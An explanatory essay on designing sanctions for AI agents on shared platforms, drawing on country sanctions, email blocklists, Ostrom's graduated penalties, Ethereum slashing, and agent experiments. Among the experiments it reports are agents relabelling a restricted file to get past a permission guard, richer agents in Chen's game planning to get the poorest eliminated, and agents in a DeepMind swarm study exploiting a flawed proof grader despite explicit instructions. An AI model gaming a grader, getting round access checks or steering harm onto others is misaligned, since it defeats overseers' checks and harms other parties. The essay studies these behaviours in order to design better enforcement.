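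Researchers disagree about individual countries as well. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argued in 2026 that sanctions were not a major cause of Venezuela's economic collapse, since most of the fall in income came before them. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, rejects their account of the timing and says they overlook the effect of oil prices. Rodríguez is not a neutral party, since he runs a consultancy and has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela, as the mortality study discloses. That doesn't make his estimates wrong, but it is a good reason for independent researchers to repeat them.

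Sanctions can also hurt people in the countries that impose them. Rios, Barba and Gianmoena (2026), in *Do Sanctions Backfire?*, compared 129 countries and found that consumer prices rose significantly after 2022 in those that imposed sanctions on Russia. They found no robust evidence of a loss in national income per person.

### The Iraqi figures

The best-known claim about harm to bystanders proved unreliable. In 1995, two researchers estimated that sanctions had killed 567,000 Iraqi children since 1990. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces this figure to a small survey in Baghdad for which the Iraqi government supplied the interviewers. When researchers went back to some of the mothers in 1996 and 1997, they could not confirm many of the deaths. Few people noticed the correction, and Pape repeated the original figure in his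 1997 paper.

A much larger survey in 1999, which Unicef carried out with the government, seemed to support the claim. It suggested that child mortality in government-controlled areas had more than doubled, from 56 to 131 deaths per 1,000 births. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued. Three surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall instead put the rate for the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that his government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted.

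Other estimates also varied widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a paper on child health in Iraq, cites one estimate of at most 68,000 extra deaths between 1991 and 1996 and another of 380,000 to 480,000 between 1991 and 1998.

None of this shows that the sanctions were harmless. Dyson and Cetorelli say the sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine, and suggest that government rationing probably softened the effect. The false survey also doesn't undermine the 2025 mortality study, because that study's child-mortality data come from the United Nations, which had revised its estimates for Iraq in 2009.

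Opponents of sanctions used the false figures to argue that the policy was killing children, and in 2010 Tony Blair cited the 1999 survey's death rate to defend the invasion of Iraq. A sanctioned operator would be in a similar position to the Iraqi government, since it would have the best records of its clients' losses and a strong reason to exaggerate those losses. The platform that imposed the sanction would have a reason to understate them.

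### What carries over to AI agents

The death toll from sanctions on countries doesn't carry over to AI agents, because most agents don't control a country's supply of food or medicine, and clients can often change services in a day, while few people can leave their country so easily. Pape attributes the failure of sanctions mainly to nationalism, which makes people willing to suffer for their government. Clients are unlikely to feel that way about a booking agent. A platform can also shut an agent out at once, whereas even successful sanctions in Hufbauer and colleagues' data lasted more than four years on average.

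Burden-shifting is more likely to carry over. An operator that loses half its access to the clinics' calendars will probably use the rest for the clients who pay most. Overcompliance could also occur. If a marketplace penalises anyone who deals with a banned agent, cautious agents may refuse to deal with every agent from the same operator, or with any whose ownership they can't check.

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where the countries had been on cordial terms beforehand, and in 19 percent where they had been hostile. Friendly countries have more trade and goodwill to lose. How well shunning works on an AI agent likewise depends on what the agent has to lose.

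States have also been slow to measure what their sanctions do. Chatham House (2025), a British policy institute, recommended that governments regularly review the success and unintended consequences of their sanctions, and develop a single metric for both. Designers of agent platforms could measure both from the start, since a platform already records who used which agent.

### Email blocklists and pressure on the provider

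Email is a closer comparison than diplomacy, because independent operators run it and no central authority decides who may send a message. Each operator chooses what mail to accept, and many consult blocklists, which are lists of internet addresses that have sent spam. The groups that publish these lists can't stop anyone from sending mail, so a listing matters only because many operators choose to refuse mail from the listed addresses.

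A spammer can move to a neighbouring address at the same hosting provider within minutes, so some blocklists have listed the whole address range of a provider that kept a spammer as a customer. Messages from the provider's other customers, such as a school or a small shop, then no longer arrive, although these customers have never sent spam.

Defenders of this practice say that pressure from these bystanders makes the provider act. Suppose a spammer pays a provider 500 a month, and 1,000 other customers pay 10 each. If a blocklist covers only the spammer's current address, the spammer moves to another and the provider loses no money. If it covers the provider's whole range and more than 50 of the other customers threaten to leave, the provider earns more by getting rid of the spammer. Defenders add that nobody is obliged to accept anyone else's mail, and that customers can choose a provider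 that doesn't tolerate spam.

Blocklisting an entire internet provider has worked as a way to make it drop a customer. In October 2011, the blocklist publisher Spamhaus asked a Dutch provider, A2B Internet, to stop serving CyberBunker, a hosting company that Spamhaus accused of hosting spammers. A2B blocked only one address. Spamhaus then listed all of A2B's addresses, and A2B cut CyberBunker off, but it complained to the Dutch police that Spamhaus had committed extortion.

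The conflict later harmed people who had even less to do with it. In March 2013, after another dispute over CyberBunker, attackers flooded Spamhaus with traffic in one of the largest such attacks until then. The attack also strained some of the exchange points that carry other people's internet traffic, although accounts differ on how much ordinary users noticed.

Harming bystanders to put pressure on a provider works only if the bystanders know why they are suffering and can do something about it, and if the provider can stop the offender. Evidence from sanctions against states is consistent with this. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 47 percent of cases against democracies and 28 percent against autocracies, though their fuller statistical analysis only modestly supported this pattern. Customers who can switch providers have an influence over them that the subjects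 of a dictatorship lack over their government.

But customers who can leave easily also suffer least from a blocklist. Those who can't leave suffer longer and can do little to pressure the provider except complain, so the defence is weakest for the customers who are harmed most. It is stronger when the sanction covers all the agents of one operator, which controls and can correct them, than when it covers every agent that happens to rent space from the same hosting company.

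### Whether anyone has measured the harm to clients

None of the experiments with AI agents described so far measured how much sanctions harmed the agents' clients. Ye and Steinhardt came closest by recording how many compliant agents each scheme removed, but they didn't track what happened to the people those agents would have served. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion and the firms' profits. Studies of client harm may exist, but designers can't get an estimate of it from the main experiments on enforcement.

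*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, lists cascades of punishment and failures of repair among the ways a society of agents can go wrong. It proposes testing the same agents under different arrangements for enforcement and for repairing the damage, and argues that the aim should not simply be to maximise cooperation.

A platform could measure the harm to clients directly. It would need to know how many people were using an agent on the day it was sanctioned, how long each went without a service, and how many never found another. It would also have to follow the clients of a similar, unsanctioned agent, since people stop using services for many other reasons. Given the experience in Iraq, it would be sensible for someone other than the operator or the platform to question a random sample of the clients.

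## Choosing a sanction that spares bystanders

The clinics that banned the booking agent had milder options. They could have warned its operator, or let it hold only one slot per patient, which would have ended the hoarding and left all 100 patients with a working service. The main sanctions differ in who bears them, how soon they stop the harm and whether anyone can undo them:

| Sanction | Who bears most of it | How soon it stops the harm | Whether it can be undone |
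|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Almost nobody | Only if the agent or its operator responds | Yes |
| Lower trust score | The operator, as business goes elsewhere | Slowly, as other agents notice | The score can, the lost business can't |
| Rate limit | Clients, through delays | At once, if the limit fits the offence | Yes, apart from the time lost |
| Loss of a tool | Clients who need that tool | At once, if the offence requires the tool | Yes, apart from the work missed |
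| Temporary exclusion | All the agent's clients | At once | Access can, a missed appointment can't |
| Permanent exclusion | All its clients, and the operator | At once, unless the operator re-registers | Only by readmission |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever supplied the money | Not by itself | Only if somebody has kept the money |

Clients usually do best under the narrowest restriction that stops the violation. In the previous section's example, an agent with 1,000 clients hoards appointments and wastes 10,000 minutes of the public's time a day. Suppose each client loses three minutes a day under a rate limit, or 3,000 minutes in total. If the limit stops the hoarding, it makes up for that loss in about seven hours. Clients lose 30,000 minutes when the agent is excluded for a day, so the exclusion has to prevent more than three days of hoarding to save time overall. But a rate limit has to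 target the hoarding itself. A cap on requests per hour would slow every client down and still let the agent hold three slots for each patient.

A platform can sometimes block only the forbidden action, without punishing the agent. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave a planning agent a restricted file. An outside organisation offered the most rewarding way to finish the job, but the agent generally needed approval before sending the file there. A guard program checked each action against the file's original permissions. It blocked forbidden attempts in 51 of 384 runs, and in 44 of those the agent still finished the task within the rules. Another guard checked only the file's current label, which some agents changed before sending the file, and 22 of its 384 runs ended in a violation.

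Blocking works only for actions that a program can recognise, such as a triple booking. It also doesn't deter agents, because they lose little by trying again.

Idowu and colleagues describe a "soft exclusion", a penalty between a rate limit and a full ban, in which the agent keeps working but deals with fewer partners, gets no high-value jobs and faces closer checks. *Agoran* (2025), a design for a marketplace where agents negotiate over mobile-network resources, has a similar penalty. An agent gets a warning for a borderline message and an automatic fine, which temporarily reduces its influence, for a malicious or invented one.

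### Starting small

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known argument for mild first penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations with others that had failed to do so. Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with repeated or more serious violations, were one of eight features she found in the communities that had succeeded.

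In Japanese villages that shared mountain land, a villager caught cutting fodder too early could often settle the matter by giving the guard some cash and saké. Villagers who committed worse offences lost equipment or paid a larger fine, and the last resort was banishment. In the irrigation communities of eastern Spain, fines were usually small compared with what a farmer could gain by taking water out of turn in a drought, yet most farmers obeyed.

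Those Spanish fines fail the deterrence condition, so something else must have made farmers comply. Ostrom argues that people follow a rule as long as they believe most others do. A small fine reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that the guards are catching people. A heavy fine for a single lapse in a bad year could make a normally loyal member resentful.

Her evidence comes from case studies, so it can't establish that graduated sanctions caused the communities to last. The villagers also knew one another, had long memories and could not easily leave. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found her principles generally well supported, but those studies were also of human communities.

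Penalties that start small and escalate also protect honest agents from a judge's mistakes, and this argument doesn't depend on human psychology. In the section on guilt, a test that wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest agents per round removed 79 percent of them within 15 rounds when a single flag meant exclusion. If exclusion takes three flags and the errors are independent, the test removes 18 percent. With a 1 percent error rate, requiring three flags instead of one reduces wrongful exclusions from 14 percent to 0.04 percent. If the test catches 90 percent of violations, an agent that breaks the rule in every round stays a little over two rounds longer on average. However, if the test repeatedly mistakes the same harmless habit for a violation, the errors aren't independent and escalating penalties only delay the wrongful exclusion.

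A ladder does little to deter a first offence. If that offence brings only a warning, an agent can gain 7 units by defecting once and lose nothing, and an operator that can easily re-register its agent can do this repeatedly. A ladder therefore suits violations that are often accidental and individually do little damage, while sanctions for a grave offence should start further up.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such a ladder on language-model agents in the market experiment described earlier. Their software rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence had not lasted for enough consecutive rounds. It also granted 30 credits for improved conduct, of which firms used 24. Collusion fell sharply, which supports enforcement with graduated sanctions. However, the main comparison did not include a single fixed penalty, so the experiment does not show that graduating the sanctions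 helped.

### Agents that don't remember being punished

Unlike a villager who remembers paying a fine, many AI agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent that a platform punishes in one session may repeat the offence in the next.

Johnson (2026) designed the protocol in *Deliberative Curation* with this problem in mind. It governs a knowledge base that agents write and review together, and its sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally a ban. Johnson expects these sanctions to deter agents that have memories and operators who pay attention. They can only contain other agents, since the system enforces a rate limit whether or not the agent knows about it.

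Containment is still worth having, but it changes which sanctions make sense. A warning does nothing to an agent that won't remember it, and a one-week ban protects the platform only for that week. A sanction can affect later conduct only if the agent is told of it each time it starts work. Johnson's protocol lets agents and operators look up their status, but an agent that has forgotten a sanction has no reason to check. The notices that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues inserted into every firm's prompt therefore seem safer.

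Even an agent that receives such a signal may ignore it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that after a verified breach, an agent's partners should each narrow their dealings with it in proportion to the breach and restore them once it has put things right. The paper notes that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct.

Johnson also separates broken agents from hostile ones. If an agent makes random errors, such as badly formatted or duplicate submissions, the protocol quarantines it. Its votes count for less and its work joins a low-priority queue, but it doesn't move up the ladder. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. A systematic bias, such as repeatedly voting down good work, counts as a sign of hostility. Quarantine spares the clients of an agent with a software fault from the effects of a ban. But a hostile agent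 could add random errors to look broken, and its operator could claim a fault that doesn't exist.

None of this has been properly tested. Johnson simulated 100 agents in two scenarios, running each 30 times, and reports that no agent broke enough rules to reach even the first level of sanctions. Switching the sanctions off changed none of the results. Yet the paper also reports that 3 to 7 percent of honest or broken agents received sanctions at the second level or above. Because the two reports contradict each other, a designer shouldn't use those percentages as an error rate.

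### When the operator is the better target

An operator remembers penalties even if its agent doesn't, and can rewrite the prompt, replace the model or pay compensation. At the higher levels, Johnson's protocol therefore notifies the operator so that it can pause the agent and fix the fault.

The operator is the better target when somebody can identify it, when it profits from the violation or can prevent it, and when the sanction doesn't shut down its other services. Suppose an operator runs five agents with 200 clients each, and one agent breaks a rule. Excluding that agent affects 200 clients, while excluding all five affects 1,000. A fine doesn't interrupt anyone's service. A ban on taking new clients doesn't affect existing ones but still prevents the operator from growing.

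Sanctioning the operator makes less sense if someone has stolen the agent's credentials, or if the fault lies in a model that hundreds of operators rent from the same company. It could be reasonable to make the operator switch the agent off in both cases, but fining the operator for something it couldn't have prevented would only give it a reason to avoid the platform.

### Deposits, and whose money is lost

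A deposit lets a platform fine an operator without having to find or sue it. Proof-of-stake blockchains have the most experience with this. On these networks, computers called validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on one another's proposals. Each validator has a deposit, or stake, and the network destroys part of it (known as slashing) if the validator commits certain offences.

*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) lists three offences for validators on Ethereum: proposing two different blocks for the same time slot, sending conflicting votes for the same slot, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which amounts to backing two incompatible histories. Each offence leaves two signed messages that contradict each other, so other validators can check the proof without assessing anyone's motives. The network then fines and removes the offender.

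A validator that goes offline receives only a minor penalty, since going offline is unlikely to be malicious. According to *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021), a validator that submits valid proof of wrongdoing in a block receives a reward.

Slashing is rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases from the system's launch to 15 May 2023, of which 230 concerned votes and 18 concerned blocks. The network identified 81 percent of the violations within ten slots, or about two minutes. Evidence that an AI agent has broken a rule is usually less clear and slower to arrive.

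*Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022) points out that a network can slash a validator only if proof of a violation arrives before the validator withdraws its stake. If faults in an agent's security audits typically surface within six months, the agent's deposit must likewise stay locked for at least that long. An operator that could otherwise earn 5 percent a year on its money loses 25 units by locking up 1,000 units for six months, even if it never breaks a rule.

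Even a clearly proven offence may be an accident. An operator can break Ethereum's rules by unintentionally running the same validator on a main computer and a backup. *Towards an Optimal Staking Design* (2024) warns that slashing therefore puts honest validators at risk, and that stricter penalties may keep some from joining, which makes the network less secure.

Ethereum deals with this partly by raising the penalty when many validators fail together. Besides a small fixed penalty, each offender loses

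stake × min(1, 3 × s)

where *s* is the share of all the money staked on the network that belongs to validators slashed within about 18 days before or after. For a stake of 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, this gives:

| Share of the network's stake slashed in that period | Extra loss per validator |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 ether |
| 1% | 1 ether |
| 10% | 9.6 ether |
| One third or more | 32 ether |

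An operator loses little of its stake for an isolated mistake but all of it for joining a coordinated attack by a third of the network. The formula penalizes shared faults in the same way as attacks. If a bug in popular software makes a tenth of the network sign conflicting votes, each affected operator loses almost a third of its stake for the programmers' mistake.

The same problem would be worse for AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same model and start misbehaving together when its maker updates it. A linked penalty would encourage operators to use different models, which reduces the risk of shared failures, but it could also ruin small operators with no practical alternative. A platform could instead raise the penalty only when it has evidence that the agents coordinated.

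Taking money from an operator's deposit doesn't interrupt anyone's service, but it harms bystanders when some of that money belongs to them. On some networks, such as Cosmos, holders of the currency can delegate it to a validator and share both the income and the losses. Suppose a validator has 10 units of its own and 990 from delegators, and the network takes 5 percent for signing two conflicting blocks. The validator loses 0.5 units and the delegators lose 49.5, so 99 percent of the fine falls on people who made no mistake.

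Pooled schemes spread the loss further. *Canonical LST* (2026) describes one for the Tezos blockchain, in which people hold tokens that represent shares of a common pool. If the network slashes a validator, the token's exchange rate drops at once. In a pool of 10,000 units, a loss of 50 costs every holder 0.5 percent. Holders can see from the public record which validator was at fault, when it was slashed and by how much, but they still bear the loss.

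The usual defence of penalising delegators for a validator's fault is that they earn income from the validator and should choose a careful one. This is fairer than punishing a patient who needs an appointment, since delegators are investors who accepted the risk. But most of them can't inspect a validator's backup procedures, and the holder of a pool token may not choose the validator at all. Rocket Pool, an Ethereum staking service, takes losses from the validator operator's own contribution first. An agent marketplace could similarly require operators to deposit a minimum amount of their own money, and take every fine from that deposit before using anyone else's. It could also hold a forfeited deposit until the appeal period ends, because money that has been destroyed can't be returned after a successful appeal.

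### Cutting off new business first

Browser makers have had to punish companies whose clients they didn't want to hurt. A website proves its identity to a browser with a digital certificate from a company called a certificate authority. If a browser stops trusting that authority, visitors to its clients' websites see a security warning, although the websites did nothing wrong.

In 2024 the certificate authority in question was Entrust, which had repeatedly broken the industry's rules and failed to make the improvements it promised. In one case it issued more than 26,000 certificates with a formal defect and put off cancelling them because its customers would have had to replace them in a hurry. An offender can thus use its own customers as an excuse for further violations.

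In June 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would reject new Entrust certificates from November. Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Certificates issued before the deadline kept working until they expired, which could take up to about 13 months. Websites had more than four months' notice and could buy from many other authorities. Entrust also arranged to sell certificates issued by a competitor, so websites could keep the same supplier.

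This approach works only if the old certificates are still safe to trust. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers withdrew trust from DigiNotar within days, without waiting for its certificates to expire. The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates on its own websites, and at its request Microsoft delayed the update that blocked them in the Netherlands. More notice would have spared Dutch websites some disruption but left other people exposed to surveillance.

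The clinics could combine both approaches by immediately capping the booking agent at one slot per patient, announcing that they will accept no new patients from it after two weeks, and honouring existing bookings. The cap would stop the harm, and the notice period would give clients time to move. Notice without the cap would be dangerous, because an agent about to be excluded has no future business to lose by cheating. For the same reason, the platform should keep the operator's deposit until the last booking is complete.

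Notice is of little use to clients who have no other agent to turn to. Before setting a date, the clinics should check that another agent can take 100 more patients, and that the old agent will hand over the patients' preferences and pending requests in a form the new one can read. If there is no substitute, a well-staffed phone line may help patients more than a longer notice period.

### Which agent ends up bearing the loss

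Agents may respond to a sanction rule by steering its burden onto someone else. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested this with a game in which three agents share 12 units of resources, divided equally or unequally. They have three rounds to contribute enough to a common fund to reach a target. Whenever they fall short in the first or second round, a rule decides who is eliminated, which stands for a shutdown or a loss of access. If the fund is still short after the third round, all the survivors are eliminated. Chen compared five rules:

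- *All or nothing* eliminates nobody before the final round.
- *Random* eliminates one agent by lot after each failed round.
- *Vote* eliminates the agent that receives the most votes.
- *Poorest* eliminates the agent with the fewest resources left.
- *Richest* eliminates the agent with the most resources left.

None of these rules looks at who contributed, so they can hit an agent that did its part. Chen ran them on seven models in 228 combinations of resources and targets, for a total of 33,924 games. The first five columns of figures give the average share of agents eliminated under each rule. The last gives the share of games under the *poorest* rule in which a poorest agent was eliminated:

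| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest | Poorest agent eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% | 41% |
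| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% | 63% |

The *richest* rule was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro but the most harmful for four of the other models. For each of the seven models, changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by at least 22 percentage points, and the *poorest* rule eliminated a poorest agent in at least 30 percent of its games. The *poorest* rule was not clearly the safest in any of the 228 combinations.

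Richer agents can exploit the *poorest* rule. Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and need 10. If nobody contributes in the first round, the rule eliminates the agent with 1 unit, and the other two can still reach the target afterwards with their combined 11 units. Some agents planned this in their written reasoning.

The other rules failed in different ways. Under *vote*, GPT-5.1 agents in failing games contributed only 5 percent of the target in the first round and kept their resources for bargaining. Under *richest*, GPT-4.1 mini agents tried to avoid being the richest, and each elimination took away resources the group needed. The survivors could cover the shortfall in only 33 percent of failed games, compared with 96 percent under *poorest*. Likewise, if a marketplace excludes its most capable agent, there could be nobody else able to serve that agent's clients.

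In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, Chen also deleted the sentence about eliminating the poorest agent but still enforced the rule. The rate at which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81 to 22 percent. Over three rounds it fell only from 87 to 65 percent, because agents worked out the hidden rule from the first elimination. Hiding the rule therefore gives weak protection, and it keeps agents and operators from knowing the rules they are judged by.

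The game is very simple, with three agents that can't make agreements and elimination as the only penalty. The standard prompt told agents to both survive and become the richest. When Chen gave GPT-5.1 a cooperative goal instead, the rate under the *poorest* rule dropped from 87 to 68 percent. The models are also no longer the newest. The percentages won't carry over to a real marketplace, but Chen's method can, because it changes one rule at a time and keeps the agents and the task the same.

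### What to test before use

Chen recommends setting limits in advance on how often a group may collapse and how often it may exploit one of its members, and rejecting any rule that exceeds those limits in trials with the actual models and conditions. The designer should repeat the trials whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes. After launch, the platform should monitor whether the same kind of agent keeps bearing the losses. If the scheme has to spare bystanders, the designer should also use the trials to measure how many clients lose service and for how long.

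The trials must include enough violations to trigger every sanction, or we will learn as little about the ladder from them as we did from Johnson's simulation. They should also include agents that did nothing wrong, so that a designer can file a false report against one and measure how long an appeal takes to restore it. If an appeal takes three days and the agent is excluded in the meantime, its 1,000 clients lose a total of 90,000 minutes. Under the rate limit in the earlier example, they lose 9,000. Unless the suspected violation is dangerous, the platform should therefore rate-limit the agent first and exclude it only after the appeal. The appeal should go to a different judge, not just another copy of the same language model.

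The platform should test a repaired agent before readmitting it, because an operator can easily promise a fix without making one. The platform can run the agent on the cases it failed and on similar ones it has not seen, then let it return with a low limit that rises as it completes work properly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues included a comparable way back in their ladder of sanctions, where warnings and suspensions expire and firms can earn credits. A repaired agent should also offer to undo what it did, for example by releasing the slots it still holds.

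Regaining full access after a sanction must be easier than starting again under a new identity. If a newcomer gets full access after 30 satisfactory bookings and a readmitted agent needs 50, a sensible operator will abandon the old identity, and the record of the offence will disappear with it. Requiring only 20 bookings from the readmitted agent, with its record still visible and its deposit still at stake, would give the operator a reason to keep the old identity.

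## When unpunished defection is seen and copied

If the clinics had done nothing about the booking agent, the other nine agents could have watched it go on hoarding slots and keep all its fees. That would have been a *costless defection signal*, visible evidence that an agent defected without being punished. A designer needs to know how agents respond to such signals, because the benefit of a ban depends largely on how many imitators it discourages.

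A rival agent might start hoarding for three reasons. It may conclude that the clinics don't punish hoarding. It may have just learned that the calendar accepts three bookings for one patient. Or it may be willing to follow the rule only while others do. A visible fine corrects the belief that hoarding goes unpunished, but the agent still knows how to hoard, and the agents that complied don't get back the slots they lost.

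### How one agent can stop the spread

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the simplest model of this kind of imitation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each agent has a threshold, the number of others it must see defecting before it defects too.

Suppose ten agents have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The agent with threshold 0 defects without seeing anyone else defect. The agent with threshold 1 sees this and defects too, the agent with threshold 2 then sees two defectors and joins them, and this continues until all ten defect. In the common-pot example, this would reduce each agent's earnings from 30 units to 10.

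If the second agent's threshold is raised from 1 to 2 and the rest stay the same, the agent with threshold 0 still defects, but no other agent does, because each needs to see at least two defectors first. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, while the number of defectors falls from ten to one. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss the danger. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the point that a group does not necessarily have the properties its members have.

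The group that stopped at one defector is still fragile. Suppose the agent with threshold 9 crashes for a single round, and the others mistake its missing contribution for defection. The two agents with threshold 2 now see two apparent defectors and defect too. When the crashed agent recovers, three agents are really defecting, which is enough for the agent with threshold 3 to defect, and soon all ten do. The platform could have prevented this by explaining the crash before the next round.

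If all ten agents run on the same model and have the same threshold, defection spreads to all the others or to none. With a threshold of 1, a single defection makes the other nine defect at once. With a threshold of 2, nobody copies a lone defector, but a second defector makes the other eight defect. In a mixed group, defection may spread to everyone more slowly, which gives an enforcer time to respond.

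### How unpunished violations weaken a threat

The threshold model doesn't explain why an agent has a particular threshold. One explanation is that each unpunished defection changes the agent's estimate of its own risk.

Take an agent that could gain 7 units by defecting and would pay a fine of 14 if punished. By the deterrence condition, it should comply as long as it believes the chance of punishment is above one half. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 75 percent and holds this belief about as firmly as if it had seen four defections, three of them punished. Statisticians represent such a belief with a Beta(3, 1) distribution. The agent then adds each new case it sees to the tally:

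estimated chance of punishment = (3 + punished) / (4 + punished + unpunished)

| Unpunished defections seen | Estimated chance of punishment | Expected fine | Net gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 10.5 | −3.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 8.4 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 43% | 6.0 | +1.0 |

After three unpunished defections, the agent does better by defecting. One visible punishment would bring its estimate of the chance of punishment back to 50 percent, where it is indifferent, so two punishments are needed to deter it again.

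A long record of enforcement makes the agent's estimate slower to change. If the 75 percent estimate came from 40 past cases instead of four, the agent would have to see 21 unpunished defections before the estimate fell below one half. A new platform has no such record, so its first few cases matter most. The platform could double the fine to 28, and the agent would then comply until it had seen nine unpunished defections. But a larger fine does more damage when the verdict is wrong.

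Agents can only learn from punishments they see. Suppose a platform punishes eight of ten defections by quietly deducting money from the operators' deposits. If agents see all ten defections and none of the fines, their estimate of the chance of punishment falls to 3/14, or 21 percent. If they see the fines too, it rises to 11/14, or 79 percent. The enforcement is the same in both cases, but it deters other agents only when they see the fines. A slow fine has a similar problem, because the defection looks unpunished until the fine arrives.

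In the model, agents are assumed to weigh evidence sensibly, and every case is assumed to be equally relevant. A real agent might reasonably discount a case in which the defector was much larger or harder to identify. An agent without memory would start each session at 75 percent again unless the evidence is stored where it can read it.

### What people do when others break the rules

Many people comply only if others do. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr showed this in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), using a public goods game with groups of four and the same payoffs as Fehr and Gächter's punishment experiment. They asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. The students played only once and nobody could punish them, so contributing nothing always earned a student the most.

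Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others contributed more. About 30 percent contributed nothing, no matter what others gave. Another 14 percent raised their contributions as others gave more, but only up to a point, and then lowered them. The conditional cooperators tended to give slightly less than the others' average, so cooperation could decay even without determined free-riders. If every member of a group gives 90 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, a contribution of 20 units shrinks to 7 after ten rounds.

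It's harder to show that people copy violations for this reason and not because they expect to go unpunished. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, separated the two by removing the threat of punishment. They had 466 people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported, so anyone could lie without risk. Information about other people's lying still led to more lying. A drop in the perceived risk of punishment can't explain the increase, because there was no risk to begin with.

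Learning how often others cheat can also reduce cheating. In a related experiment that Heiko Rauhut published in 2013, some people learned how many others had lied and others did not. Among people who had underestimated the lying, the informed lied more than twice as much as the uninformed. Among those who had overestimated it, the informed lied less than half as much. Publishing the true number of violations may therefore help if agents overestimate how common cheating is.

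The best-known field evidence comes from *The Spreading of Disorder* (2008), by Kees Keizer, Siegwart Lindenberg and Linda Steg. In the Dutch city of Groningen, they hung flyers on bicycles parked in an alley where a sign forbade graffiti. When the wall was clean, 33 percent of the cyclists threw the flyer on the ground, and when it had graffiti on it, 69 percent did. In another experiment, they left an envelope sticking out of a mailbox with a banknote visible inside. Thirteen percent of passers-by stole the envelope when the mailbox was clean, compared with 27 percent when it had graffiti on it.

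In these cases, people saw that one rule had been broken and then broke a different one. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, a 2024 working paper, calls this a norm spillover and studies it in the laboratory and the workplace. If AI agents behave similarly, a platform that ignores fake reviews may also get more hoarding.

However, the size of the Groningen effects is uncertain. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker argued in 2014 that the observers knew which condition they were recording, that nobody had checked whether different observers agreed, and that passers-by might have influenced one another. Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring ran three similar field experiments in Germany and also found that violations of one rule led to more violations of that rule and of others. But in their data, disorder made a difference only when little was at stake.

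Designers also cannot assume that language models are conditional cooperators. In the CoopEval benchmark, models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Finding out how agents respond to visible violations requires observing them in groups.

### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

Researchers at Google DeepMind did this by accident in the experiment with mathematical problems mentioned earlier. They published it on 3 September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They had wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

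One hundred agents were given 71 mathematical problems to solve in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The problems ranged from easy exercises to questions that mathematicians have not yet answered. According to the technology site tbreak, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions, but each had a different mathematical persona. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a solution, the system added it to the library and permanently closed that problem to everyone else.

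Every agent's prompt required genuine proofs and stated that the system would detect any attempt to get around the checks and reject the submission with zero credit. But the grader checked the form of a submission, not whether it proved the intended claim. After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent, prover-theta, found a way to get a worthless proof accepted. Over the next 27 minutes, the group "solved" the remaining 34. The pace rose from about one problem every 92 seconds to one every 48, even though the easiest problems were presumably gone.

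The researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the prompt |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and tried to stop the others |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the flaw, and 14 of those (37 percent) used it, which is more worrying than the headline rate of 14 percent. But of the 29 agents that knew about it and at first held back, only five later used it.

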